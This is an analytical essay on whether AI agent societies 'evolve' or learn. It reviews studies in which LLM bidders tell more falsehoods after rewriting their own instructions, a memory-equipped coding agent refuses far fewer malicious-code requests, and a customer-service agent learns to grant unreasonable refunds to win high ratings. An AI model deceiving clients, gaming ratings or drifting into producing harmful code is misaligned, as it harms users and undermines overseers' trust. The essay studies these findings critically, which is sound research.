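# Telling learning from evolution in societies of AI agents

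## What happens in a run, and what evolution requires

A simulated society of AI agents is a computer program in which several agents act in a shared environment over many rounds, each using a large language model to choose its actions. Researchers build such societies to study cooperation, conflict and the growth of norms. They often report that the agents "evolved" a trait such as selfishness or a habit of deceiving. This can mean that individual agents learned, changing their behavior after some experience, or that the population changed by natural selection because some kinds of agent left more copies than others.

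In a constructed example, ten agents draw on one stock of fish that regrows a little each round. In round 1 each agent takes about 3 units. By round 30 each takes about 8, the stock is close to collapse, and the report on the run says that the agents "evolved to be selfish". All ten agents run on the same model, nobody altered that model during the simulation, and no agent was replaced. Apart from the fish, the only thing that physically changed was the text the agents read, because after each round the program added a record of everyone's catch to what each agent would read next.

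### How an agent society works

A language model turns text into more text, and its weights, a very large set of numbers, determine how. In most agent societies the model is frozen, meaning its weights stay the same for the whole run (one continuous simulation, from its starting state until it ends or someone resets it). The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to put whatever an agent seems to remember back into the prompt, the text it sends to the model at each step.

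Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) express this in symbols in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*. An agent has a model ψ, a context C that holds its prompt and memory, and a set of tools. Its policy, which gives the probability of each possible action after an observation, depends on θ = (ψ, C), so a change in either ψ or C can change the agent's behaviour. In the fishing case, ψ stays constant and C grows.

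A fuller example is *TerraLingua* (2026), a grid world from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. At every step, each agent receives the same system prompt, which states the rules of the world, and its own text listing what it can see nearby, its energy and remaining lifetime, its personality traits, its messages, the actions open to it, and a short note it wrote to itself one step earlier. The model returns one action and a new note. The program carries out the agents' actions in random order, then starts the next step. Agents die when their energy or lifetime runs out. They can spend energy to reproduce, and the offspring inherits the parent's personality traits with some mutation.

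Many societies have no reproduction. One is *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), in which five agents, each running on a different small model, earn energy by answering exam questions. Generating each token (a word or piece of a word) uses energy, and an agent shuts down when it has none left, though a donation can restart it. Each agent's prompt contains a goal and a record of its last ten rounds.

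### Three kinds of learning within a run

Within-run learning is any change in a continuing agent's behavior that results from its experience during the run. It has three kinds, which differ in where the change occurs.

**In-context adaptation** happens when a frozen model behaves differently because the text in its prompt has changed. An agent that reads "the others took 6 units each" and then takes 6 itself has adapted in this way. The change lasts only while that text is in the prompt. In *MicroVerse* (2026), another survival simulation, the system prompt stays fixed for the whole run while new observations and memory entries arrive at every step, so the fixed instructions alone cannot explain a drift in behaviour.

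**Memory accumulation** means storing records or lessons from earlier rounds and feeding them back into later prompts. The change is in a file or database outside the model. One well-known method, Reflexion, which *EvoTest* (2025) uses as a baseline, has the agent write a comment on a failed attempt and adds it to the prompt for the next one. Memory affects the model only through the prompt, so it isn't sharply distinct from in-context adaptation, but storage makes the lesson last.

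Hansen and colleagues measured how much memory can affect agents' choices. When they removed all history from the prompts, the share of attempts that went to hard questions rose from 38.1 to 56.6 percent where agents competed, and from 36.1 to 58.3 percent where they shared a goal. The models were the same, but they had picked easier questions when the prompts included a record of past failures. Each setting had only five runs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but it was large and in the same direction in both settings.

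The last kind is **reinforcement that updates weights**. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that rewarded actions become more probable. This change remains even if every prompt and memory is deleted. If several agents share one set of weights, it affects all of them at once, including agents that never had the experience.

AI researchers commonly use "evolution" for all of this. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists "model evolution" and "memory evolution" among the main directions of work on self-evolving agents, and Gao and colleagues define a self-evolving agent as one that uses experience to modify its own parameters, context, tools or architecture to perform better. The word is harmless as a defined label, but it causes problems when people also apply conclusions from evolutionary biology to these agents.

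Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had agents bid against each other for contracts and concluded that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In game theory, this means a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common in a population. In the experiment, each agent played a session, reflected on it, and stored the lesson by rewriting its own instructions once. No agent left offspring, and no strategy gained or lost a share of a population through copying. Deception was also common before any rewriting. In one-shot bids where the prompt did not mention deception, the auditing model found at least one falsehood in 84 to 94 percent of sessions, depending on the bidder's model.

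### What natural selection requires

The standard short statement of the conditions comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential reproduction: the variants differ in their rates of survival and reproduction.
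3. Heredity: parents and offspring correlate in how much each contributes to future generations.

Later versions changed the third principle. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) points out that reproductive success itself need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, height will increase. Lewontin's later wording, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, requires only that individuals resemble their relatives more than they resemble unrelated individuals. It also describes the three conditions as necessary and sufficient. There are known cases where they are not sufficient, because offspring may tend to fall short of their parents by just enough to cancel the effect of selection. Necessity is the useful part for someone checking a claim about agents.

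None of this restricts selection to living things. Lewontin allowed for cultural inheritance, and he described test-tube experiments in which bare RNA molecules evolved once a copying enzyme was present. When the mixture contained an inhibitor, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1 minutes. By contrast, on the account he followed, the earliest organic compounds formed without any template, so he saw "no reproduction or heredity and so no possibility of natural selection" among them. System prompts can therefore evolve by natural selection if something copies them, and copies some more than others.

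The ten fishing agents fail on every count. They start with one model and one prompt, so they do not vary, apart from the randomness in the model's output. None of them reproduces, so there are no rates of reproduction to compare and no offspring to resemble anyone. The average catch still climbs from 3 to 8. All of that rise took place inside continuing agents: each went up by about 5 units, and so did the average. A steep, regular trend is thus no evidence of selection. (The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that learning by reinforcement is itself a form of selection, but even on his view these agents have no descendants.)

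In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set out to meet Lewontin's conditions. Their twenty agents solve arithmetic problems on one fixed model and differ only in their system prompts. When an agent goes bankrupt, the program replaces it with a new agent, whose prompt is a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents have no memory and get no feedback, so they cannot learn within a run. In a market that charged for every output token, average output fell from 309 to 160 tokens over 25 rounds, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. Both ended well below their levels in a neutral condition, in which the program removed and copied agents at random, so a bias in the rewording does not explain the fall.

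### When members drop out

Now suppose the fishing agents do differ from the start. Five always take 2 units and five always take 8, so the average is 5. Then four of the agents that take 2 run out of food and drop out. The average among the remaining six is (2 + 5 × 8) / 6 = 7. The group looks greedier, although no agent learned or inherited anything. This is attrition, a change in a group's average behaviour that happens because some members drop out, without any copying.

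Philosophers of biology disagree about whether attrition counts as natural selection. Godfrey-Smith discusses a case he calls "culling", in which type B dies of disease faster than type A while no one reproduces. Culling might count under Lewontin's 1970 wording, which mentions survival, but not under his later wording, which is based on number of offspring. One argument for counting it is that textbooks define evolution as change in gene frequencies, and culling changes them. The usual reply is that the definition means change across generations, so one has to wait until the survivors breed. But where generations overlap, it is unclear whose breeding one should wait for. Godfrey-Smith concludes that culling is part of a process of natural selection but is not enough on its own.

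If no agent in a society ever reproduces, no later generation will complete the process. Attrition can then only change the proportions of the variants present at the start, so the average catch in the example can never exceed 8. Copying with mutation could produce an agent that takes 12.

The competitive version of the Energy Society shows how much attrition can change an average. The three smaller models stayed active for all 30 rounds in every run. The two larger ones, which spent much more energy per round, lasted 14.0 and 5.2 rounds on average. If every agent had kept to its own mean rate, spending per active agent would still have dropped from about 230 units of energy a round to about 124 once those two were gone. Someone who saw only the average might think the society had learned to spend less.

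Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, uses the term "evolutionary pressure" for a survival game played by sixteen agents on one fixed model. One to four agents survived each of the six controlled runs. Agents in those runs could not reproduce, and no strategies passed from one game to the next. (A separate run with reproduction produced three offspring.) The pressure could affect which agents survived and what the model did when its prompt described a food shortage, but neither effect requires inheritance.

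### Three senses of "selfish"

The word "selfish" in "evolved to be selfish" is as imprecise as "evolved". In its plainest sense, it describes an action's effect, which is that it benefits the agent and harms others. Taking 8 units from a failing stock is selfish in this sense, and a log of actions and payoffs is enough to show it.

In a second sense, an agent is selfish if its motive is its own gain. For language-model agents, the most visible evidence of motive is the goal in the prompt, which researchers usually write. Hansen and colleagues told agents in one condition to maximize their own energy and in the other to maximize the group's total energy. No agent given the first instruction donated in the baseline setting, but one agent given the second, using the same model, spent 29 percent of its actions on donations. The log of the fishing agents contains no such evidence. An agent might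 take 8 units for its own gain or because it is continuing the pattern of numbers it has just read.

In evolutionary theory, a trait can also be called selfish if it spreads because it helps its bearer reproduce. Even generosity could be selfish in this sense if generous agents left more copies. The frugal, mostly wrong calculators in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market fit this sense well, because their prompts spread by keeping the agents that carried them solvent. The agents did not know the payment rule, and Pilgrim and colleagues stress that the result arose with "no agent pursuing its own self-interest". The fishing agents cannot be selfish in this sense, because they do not reproduce.

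### Why the choice of process matters

Anyone dealing with the behaviour needs to know which process produced it. In the table, a reset clears all histories and memories, including lessons written into instructions, but leaves the current agents, inherited prompts and weights in place.

| Process | After the reset | A new agent | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context adaptation | The behaviour goes, and may return as the prompt fills up | Starts like the original agents, until it reads a similar history | Change what the prompt shows, or the rules of the environment |
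| Memory accumulation | The behaviour goes, and may return with new experience | Starts like the original agents, unless it receives an old memory | Edit or clear the memory; change what the program stores |
| Weight updates | The behaviour stays | Shows it from the first step, if it runs on the updated weights | Restore earlier weights, or retrain with another reward |
| Attrition | The altered mix of agents stays | Resembles the pool it comes from | Bring back the lost members, or stop them from dropping out |
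| Selection on copied prompts | The behaviour stays | Tends to resemble its parent | Change which agents the program copies, or return to the founding prompts |

In the fishing case, a reset would bring the catch back to about 3 units in round 1, but it would probably climb again because the model, the rules and the display of other agents' catches would be unchanged. A designer who took the word "evolved" literally might try to breed restraint by copying the prompt of the agent with the smallest catch, which would achieve nothing because all ten prompts are the same. A cap on the catch, or a prompt that no longer lists what the others took, would be more likely to work. In the token market, clearing memories would do nothing because those agents never had any. The designer would have to change the payment rule or how parents are chosen.

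## Listing what changes during a run and what is copied

The program's code, prompts and logs usually show which of these processes produced a behaviour, but a graph of the average won't. Many papers print enough of this material to answer five questions. The order of the questions matters because a "no" partway down makes the rest unnecessary.

1. **What differs between the first round and the last?** Compare the model's weights, the prompt, the memory, the tools and the list of agents. A part that stayed the same cannot explain a change on its own. Changes in the environment, such as a shrinking stock of fish, belong on the list too, although they can affect a frozen model only through its prompt.
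2. **Does each agent change, or does the mix of agents change?** Follow the agents one by one through the log. If those present from start to finish behave at the end as they did at the start, and the average has still moved, the cause is who joined or left. Both kinds of change can happen in one run.
3. **Does the program copy anything from one agent to a new one?** Write down exactly what it copies: a prompt, a memory file, some code, a set of scores. If it copies nothing, new agents inherit nothing, and the remaining candidates are within-run learning and attrition. (Imitation between agents that are already present is a separate matter.)
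4. **Does the copied part affect the behaviour in question?** A new agent may inherit its parent's strength score and still bargain like every other newcomer. A direct check is to swap the copied part between agents and see whether the behaviour moves with it.
5. **Does success affect which agents the program copies?** Look for the rule that picks parents. If it picks them at random, a copied trait can still spread by luck, or because the copying step keeps altering it in one direction, but its success plays no part.

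### A survival game without inherited strategies

The first example is the Survival Arena, the game in which Pasichnyk put agents under "evolutionary pressure". Sixteen agents, all running on a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet, live on a 9-by-9 grid. Eight sites regrow food and five produce tokens, a second currency. Each agent has scores for strength, speed, intelligence, sociability, endurance and charisma. Every turn, it can gather, move, attack, trade, rest or train. Training raises one of its scores. The agent also loses some food each turn as upkeep, and it dies when its food runs out. The amount of upkeep is the only setting that differs between the six main runs.

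| Upkeep per turn | Trades | Attacks | All actions | Survivors | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 76 | 648 | 3 | 60 |
| 2 (repeat) | 12 | 85 | not given | 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 537 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 419 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 308 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 201 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk sees an inverted U in the trade counts, with cooperation highest under medium pressure. The paper's title refers to the Yerkes-Dodson law, the psychological law that performance peaks at moderate stress.

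The weights and the prompt template stay the same throughout a run. The numbers in the prompt change with the agent's food, health, position and neighbours. Training can also raise an agent's scores. Pasichnyk describes the prompt as containing recent actions, but the printed template has no place for them, so it is unclear how much an agent could learn from its own past. The largest change is in the list of agents, because most of them die.

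The program adds no new agents and so copies nothing, which leaves only the deaths and the model's response to a shortage as explanations. This fits Pasichnyk's discussion, where he attributes all the behaviour to the model's pretrained policy. "Scarcity" would describe the pressure just as well without suggesting heredity.

Deaths during a run also affect how to read the counts, because agents that die early take fewer actions. Attacks fell from 76 at the lowest upkeep, 2, to 19 at the highest, 7, but their share of all actions fell only from 11.7 to 9.5 percent. Most of the drop therefore came from the smaller number of actions rather than from growing restraint. Adjusting for the number of actions also changes the comparison for trades. Agents completed 1.7 trades per hundred actions at the lowest upkeep, 6.9 at an upkeep of 5 and 4.0 at the highest. Trading still peaks at an upkeep of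 5, but agents at the highest upkeep traded more than twice as often per action as agents at the lowest.

Even the peak is uncertain, because each setting had only one run, except for an upkeep of 2, which was repeated because of a configuration error. Pasichnyk takes the close match between those two runs (12 trades against 11) as a sign that runs vary little. But two earlier validation runs, with the same upkeep and the same number of resource sites, produced 37 trades and 4 trades, and 37 is higher than the supposed peak of 29. Those runs used the previous version of the program, so the comparison is imperfect, but with a spread that wide, six runs can't establish a curve. Pasichnyk lists the single runs as a limitation and plans to repeat the experiment with more random seeds.

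In the one run with reproduction, eight agents were "providers", who could propose to reproduce, and eight were "choosers", who could accept or refuse after seeing the provider's scores and resources. An offspring received the average of its parents' scores plus random noise. The run had 17 attempts at reproduction, 3 births and no attacks. Pasichnyk compares this with the 76 attacks in one of the low-upkeep runs and concludes that sexual selection, meaning competition for mates, eliminates aggression.

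Here an offspring inherits scores but not a policy. It makes decisions with the same model and the same kind of prompt as every other agent. The scores might still affect attacking, because strength determines an attack's damage and appears in the prompt, where a high value could make the model more likely to fight. Nobody tested this. Success could also affect who reproduces, since reproduction uses up food and tokens and choosers can see what a provider owns. Three births are far too few to show whether it did.

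The count of zero attacks is a stronger reason to doubt an evolutionary explanation. Selection can remove aggression during a run only if some agents attack and leave fewer offspring than the others. In this run no agent attacked, not even the sixteen founders on their first turns, so whatever prevented attacks was present before the first birth.

The prospect of reproducing might explain the difference, as Pasichnyk suggests, but the comparison cannot isolate it. The run with reproduction also used a newer version of the program, a smaller grid (7 by 7) and fewer turns (40 instead of 60), and it gave the agents two new actions, reproducing and sending messages. The shorter run cannot account for the difference alone, since 76 attacks in 60 turns would be about 51 in 40 turns at the same rate. The new actions might, because the model picks one action per turn and had a different set to choose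 from. A fairer comparison would run the new version several times with the option to reproduce and several times without it. As for selection on strategies, the paper lists their inheritance between games as future work.

### What "self-evolving" means for a single agent

The Survival Arena at least has a population. In much of the work on "self-evolving" agents, the thing that evolves is one agent. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, define the process with an update rule:

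θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ stands for everything about the agent that can change: its language model, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of steps it follows to do a task). The trajectory τ is the sequence of situations and actions in one task. The feedback r comes from the environment or from the agent's own assessment. The function f is whatever procedure turns these into the new version of the agent, θ′. The same procedure then updates the new version after each later task.

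Suppose a fishing agent takes 8 units, reads that the stock has fallen, and stores the note "take 5 next time". Its memory has changed, but its model, tools and workflow have not. This is evolution under the definition, but in this report's terms it is learning within the run, through memory accumulation. The formula doesn't include a second agent, the number of copies, or any resemblance between parent and offspring. The authors call such updates "misevolution" when they lead to unintended or harmful behaviour.

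Their best-known result concerns memory. They ran SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts, on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B model. The agent worked through 50 software problems for three rounds and stored what it had learned. They then gave it the 160 requests for malicious code in the RedCode-Gen test. It refused 99.4 percent of them without the memory and 54.4 percent with the memory in its prompt. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

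The weights were the same both times, so the cause lies in the text the model read, which differed in two ways. Before, the instruction was one sentence telling the model that it was a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, the prompt contained the stored strategies and a new instruction to learn from successful past tasks and use their strategies. The new instruction may have caused part of the drop in refusals. When the researchers kept the memories but told the agent to treat them as reference only and decide independently, refusals went back up to 66.9 percent. Separating the two causes would require testing the new instruction with an empty memory or with memories unrelated to coding.

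The researchers also followed a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. In each round, a simulated customer made a request, the agent chose an action such as an explanation, an exchange or a refund, and an evaluator rated the reply. The program stored the rating and showed the agent past successes and failures and each action's success rate. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten requests. Its safety stayed near the starting level until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings.

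This is a clear example of memory accumulation, with no change in weights or membership. The sudden collapse is less surprising given that a single event entered the prompt. However, ten test requests are a coarse measure, and the rating rule is uncertain because the evaluator's prompt in the paper's appendix gives high scores only to a sales representative who lies about a drone, while the test is about refunds.

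In a more controlled version, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. They built 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with three successful and three failed past interactions. In more than 60 percent of cases, top models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had scored well in the past but harmed the user or the company. They never chose such actions without memory. This experiment isolates the effect of memory better than the other two, but since the researchers wrote the history, it can't show how often agents would accumulate such memories by themselves.

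The same paper applies "evolution" to processes that differ considerably in what changes and what is copied. When two Qwen models trained on tasks they had generated themselves, their weights changed, and their safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps. In another experiment, a search procedure called AFlow tried out workflows for 20 iterations, and the researchers kept the one with the best coding score, so this process did involve selection among variants. Refusals on the malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The winning workflow made three separate attempts at each task and then selected one. The selection step tended to favour the more detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the more harmful one. Reversing these changes would require restoring old weights in the first case and editing a step in the workflow in the second.

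### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

The bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues, described earlier as a case of deception without offspring, follows the same single-agent pattern. Each of its 50 scenarios has a client with a public request and two bidders with private profiles. In one, a clothing company wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. The junior developer can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the senior developer needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, so an honest bid has to admit a shortcoming. GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders say. A second GPT-4o audits the bidders' statements against their private profiles and counts the falsehoods.

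After a session, one of the two bidders learns whether it won and what the client thought. It works out why and rewrites its own instructions. On the neutral path, it is prompted to find ways "to maximize your utility" and gets no guidance on honesty. The prompt encourages deception on a second path and forbids lying on a third. The bidder gets only one rewrite, so that the immediate effect can be seen without long-term drift.

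They repeated this with six models. Where the instructions did not mention deception, the results before and after the rewrite were:

| Model | Sessions won, before → after | Sessions with a falsehood, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% |
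| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% |

Every model won far more often and told falsehoods in slightly more sessions. The share of turns containing a falsehood rose more, by 12 to 20 percentage points, but that measure is hard to interpret. The "before" figures match those for single-turn bids. For those bids, the paper's formulas should give the same value for the share of turns and the share of sessions, but the two shares differ widely.

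Ying and colleagues conclude that agents learn to win by refining their lies. They may be right, but a bidder that reads the client's feedback can also learn which requirements matter most or how to present a price. Lying more was not enough by itself, since unadapted bidders given explicit permission to deceive lied more and still won at most 12 percent of single-turn sessions.

The bidders' success on the honesty-guided path shows little about what a bidder can achieve without lying, because they still made false claims. In a smaller set of ten scenarios, Gemini won every time on this path, with falsehoods in roughly 40 percent of its turns. Gemini and Kimi also reached 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 on the neutral path. The paper takes this as a sign of "rhetorical intensity", but its formula counts distinct deceptive claims. By that definition, the bidders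 on the honesty-guided path made more false claims in fewer turns.

The experiment also tested strategies that bidders had developed in one scenario on nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every new scenario with deception-guided strategies. Qwen won 67 percent with an honesty-guided strategy, and unadapted bidders won between 11 and 22 percent. The rewritten instructions are thus text that affects behaviour and works in new situations. If a program gave such texts to new bidders, and passed on the winners' texts more often, selection could act on them. This experiment had no such program. Only one bidder in each pair adapted, and no other bidder received its new instructions.

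### An archive that keeps and branches variants

A system that does copy successful agents is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one coding agent built around a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent's own code, including its prompts, its tools for reading and editing files and the order in which it uses them, was what could change. The system then repeated four steps:

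1. It picks a parent from an archive of all working agents so far. The chance of being picked rises with an agent's score on a coding benchmark, falls with the number of children it already has, and never reaches zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code. The result is a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks.
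4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. The parent stays there too.

After 80 rounds of this, the best agent solved 50 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20 percent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

This inventory differs from those of all the previous cases. The collection of agents changes during a run. The model's weights stay the same, and so does each agent in the archive, because a rewrite adds a new agent beside the old one. Each new agent inherits its parent's code with a modification, and agents with better scores are copied more often.

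There is also good evidence that the copied code matters. The best agent's code kept its advantage over the original code when Zhang and colleagues ran both with models that had played no part in the SWE-bench run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original code solved 19.0 percent of tasks and the best agent's code solved 59.5 percent. With o3-mini, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 23.0 and 33.0 percent. The inherited features include an editing tool that replaces a specific piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file.

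This system is closer to a breeding programme than to a society, because the agents never meet and the researchers chose the goal and the rule for picking parents. It can still count as evolution, since breeding also works through variation, heredity and unequal reproduction. How much of the improvement came from selection is harder to tell, because each parent studies its failures and tries to write a better child, whereas biological mutations are not designed to help. Scores could therefore rise even if the system ignored them when picking parents.

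The researchers also ran a version without an archive, in which the system always rewrote the latest working agent. This is a single line of self-modification, much like the update rule θ′ = f(θ, τ, r). It did worse on both benchmarks because a bad rewrite became the starting point for everything after it. With the archive, the system could return to older agents to try another branch, and could keep exploring from weak ones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, but their descendants later outscored all earlier agents.

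So keeping and branching variants contributed to the result. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preferring high scorers, because the version without an archive lacks both the preference and the branches. Comparing the full system with a version that kept the archive but picked parents at random would isolate that effect.

### When loose usage is harmless

People who call all of this "evolution" have a reasonable defence, because in ordinary English "evolve" means to change or develop over time. Astronomers, for example, speak of the evolution of a star without implying natural selection.

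"Self-evolving" is also an established label with published definitions. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, use the same update rule as Shao and colleagues and set three conditions. Some measure of success must guide the changes, the changes must outlast the current session, and the agent must make them without a person approving each step. An agent that simply stores every interaction does not qualify, so the ten fishing agents, which only receive a growing record of catches, are not even self-evolving. None of the conditions requires a population. Lin and colleagues treat change in populations as a separate type, "collective evolution", so a specialist who knows these definitions will not be misled by the label.

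The label does hide the distinction from everyone else. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, in the same paragraph as Live-SWE-Agent, a single agent that can "evolve on the fly" by changing its own tools as it works. Both kinds of system are said to evolve, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure defined on clades (an ancestor and all its descendants). That measure has no obvious use for a single agent that edits its own tools, which has no descendants.

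Shao and colleagues' main finding stays the same, and the risk is just as serious, if "the agent misevolved" is replaced with "the agent became less safe as its memory grew". Other claims can be tested in a similar way, by replacing "evolved" with "changed during the run". If the sentence still means what its author intended, the original wording is harmless. But if the replacement removes the explanation, the author was relying on natural selection and needs to give evidence of copying, inheritance and a link with success.

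Confusion between learning and evolution usually begins with phrases such as "selection pressure", "evolutionarily stable" and "across generations", because they explain or predict as well as describe. Lin and colleagues, for example, warn that self-evolution makes attacks "lineage-persistent". The phrase is accurate for a population of agents that pass their memories to offspring, and a defender would have to trace the infected agent's descendants. But a single agent with a poisoned memory file has no lineage. The attack lasts because nobody has removed the file, and restoring an earlier copy could end it, unless the agent has already carried the damage into its tools or weights.

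The claim by Ying and colleagues that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy fails the replacement test. Without the evolutionary explanation, the finding is that after one chance to reflect and rewrite their instructions, bidders won much more often and told falsehoods somewhat more often, from an already high starting rate. A designer who accepts this version would look first at the client, which cannot check what bidders say, and at the prompt used to ask a losing bidder how to maximize its utility.

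## Whether an individual's learning can be called selection

Several psychologists and philosophers have argued that learning from consequences is a selection process with the same basic structure as natural selection. If they are right, an agent's behaviour can evolve even if the agent never reproduces. This argument is a better defence for writing that an agent "evolved" during a run than the everyday meaning of the word.

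The usual example is a hungry rat in a box with a lever. Suppose an observer counts 100 of the rat's acts in the first session: 40 bouts of sniffing, 33 of grooming, 25 of standing on its hind legs, and 2 presses of the lever. From then on, each press releases a food pellet. By the tenth session, 70 acts in 100 are presses. Psychologists say the food reinforced pressing, meaning that it followed the act and made it more frequent. They call this kind of learning operant conditioning. Although there is only one rat, the mix of its acts has changed much as a population changes when one type leaves more offspring than the others.

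### Skinner's three levels

*Selection by Consequences* (Skinner, 1981) argues that individual learning is a form of selection, one of three levels at which the same causal pattern operates. A trait becomes common in a species because of its consequences for survival and reproduction. An act becomes common in an individual's behaviour because of the reinforcement that follows it. A cultural practice, such as a way of growing food, lasts because it helps the group that follows it solve its problems. The capacity to learn from reinforcement is itself a product of natural selection. Inherited behaviour works well only in conditions like those in which it evolved, whereas an animal that can learn can also cope with new ones.

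Skinner's main argument concerns purpose. On his account, the rat presses because food followed its earlier presses. The food it is about to get cannot be the cause, since a future pellet cannot cause a present act. Biologists explain eyes in the same way. Animals have eyes because some of their ancestors saw a little better than others and were more likely to pass on the difference, not in order to see.

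Selection can also build something new in small steps, and so can reinforcement. Suppose the force of a rat's presses varies from 10 to 20 grams, and the experimenter starts to give food only for presses above 18. The forceful presses become more common. Because presses still vary, some now reach 23 grams, which the rat never produced before and which attrition alone could not have produced. The experimenter can then raise the requirement again. Skinner called this procedure shaping by successive approximation.

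Skinner also noted that species and cultures pass their traits from one generation to the next, while reinforced behaviour is transmitted "only in the sense of remaining part of the repertoire of the individual". So even the best-known advocate of the idea did not claim that a learned act has offspring in the ordinary sense.

He also did not think that behaviour itself reveals the level of selection that produced it. Altruism, he wrote, may come from natural selection among relatives, from reinforcement by the people who benefit, or from a culture that trains its members to make sacrifices. Similarly, a log that shows agents becoming more generous, or more selfish, does not show which kind of process caused the change.

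### Three other versions of the idea

The psychologist Donald Campbell had described the pattern more generally in 1960 as "blind variation and selective retention". In his view, any process that gains new knowledge needs a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected. Variations are "blind" if they are produced without advance knowledge of which will succeed, even if some are more likely to occur than others. The rat's first press is blind if the rat leaned on the lever while exploring. Campbell also applied the idea to thought, in which a person can try out solutions against a mental picture of the world instead of the world itself.

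*A general account of selection* (Hull, Langman and Glenn, 2001) gives a stricter definition. It requires three processes in a repeating cycle: replication, variation, and interaction with the environment. The cycle counts as selection only if the interaction causes some variants to replicate more than others. The immune system shows that this can happen inside one body, without a population of whole organisms. A cell whose antibody happens to fit an invading microbe divides more than other cells do, and some of its descendants carry slightly altered antibodies. The rat is a harder case, because a lever press does not divide as a cell does.

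Baum, in *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process*, avoids the difficulty by replacing replication with recurrence, the tendency of a type to turn up again. Copying is then only one way for a type to recur. His population is a pool of acts that can substitute for one another. He defines acts by their effects, so a press with the paw and a press with the nose are the same act if both work the lever. Selection is differential recurrence, meaning that some types recur more often than others because of their effects. An animal's time is limited, so when one act becomes more frequent, others must become rarer.

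In the case of the rat, the four accounts compare as follows:

| Account | Population | What varies | What is retained | What plays the part of fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skinner | The rat's acts over time | Their form, such as the force of a press | A lasting change in the rat that makes pressing likelier | The reinforcement that follows an act |
| Campbell | The rat's attempts to get food | The solution it tries | The solution that worked | Whether the attempt meets the criterion, here getting food |
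| Hull and colleagues | Successive responses, linked by replication | Small differences from one response to the next | Whatever allows the response to be repeated | How far a response's effects promote its own replication |
| Baum | A pool of acts that compete for time | Acts with different effects | The tendency of each act to recur | The rate of reinforcement that each act obtains |

In every row, the population consists of the rat's acts, responses or attempts. None of these accounts supports the claim that the rat evolved.

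### Where the first press comes from

Reinforcement can act on a rat's lever pressing only after the rat has pressed the lever. *Did Skinner Miss the Point about Teaching?* (Staddon, 2006) makes this its main criticism. John Staddon does not reject the analogy between learning and selection, which he helped develop in 1971, but he thinks Skinner attended almost entirely to selection when the real puzzle is how an act or idea first appears.

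His example is a sheepdog called Sirrah, whose owner, the poet James Hogg, described him in a letter of 1818. Some 700 lambs escaped onto a Scottish moor at midnight. Hogg searched until daybreak, then found Sirrah guarding the whole flock in a ravine. According to Hogg, the dog had gathered the lambs alone in the dark. A trainer can teach a dog to sit by rewarding closer and closer approximations, but nobody had rewarded Sirrah step by step for recovering a scattered flock at night.

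Staddon adds two ways in which learning differs from natural selection. First, variation in behaviour is far from random, whereas genetic variation is largely independent of what the animal needs. Second, simply presenting a reinforcer changes the set of acts available for selection, usually by enlarging it. For instance, food might make a hungry rat sniff and gnaw around the box, and some of the gnawing might press the lever. The biological equivalent would be selection altering which mutations could occur.

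The usual reply is that a theory of selection does not have to explain where variants come from. Darwin had no correct theory of variation and even believed, as Staddon notes, that the use and disuse of a trait could produce variation. His account of what happens to variants once they exist still held after biologists corrected his view of their origin. Similarly, food can explain why presses rose from 2 in 100 to 70 in 100 even if nobody knows why the rat made the first two.

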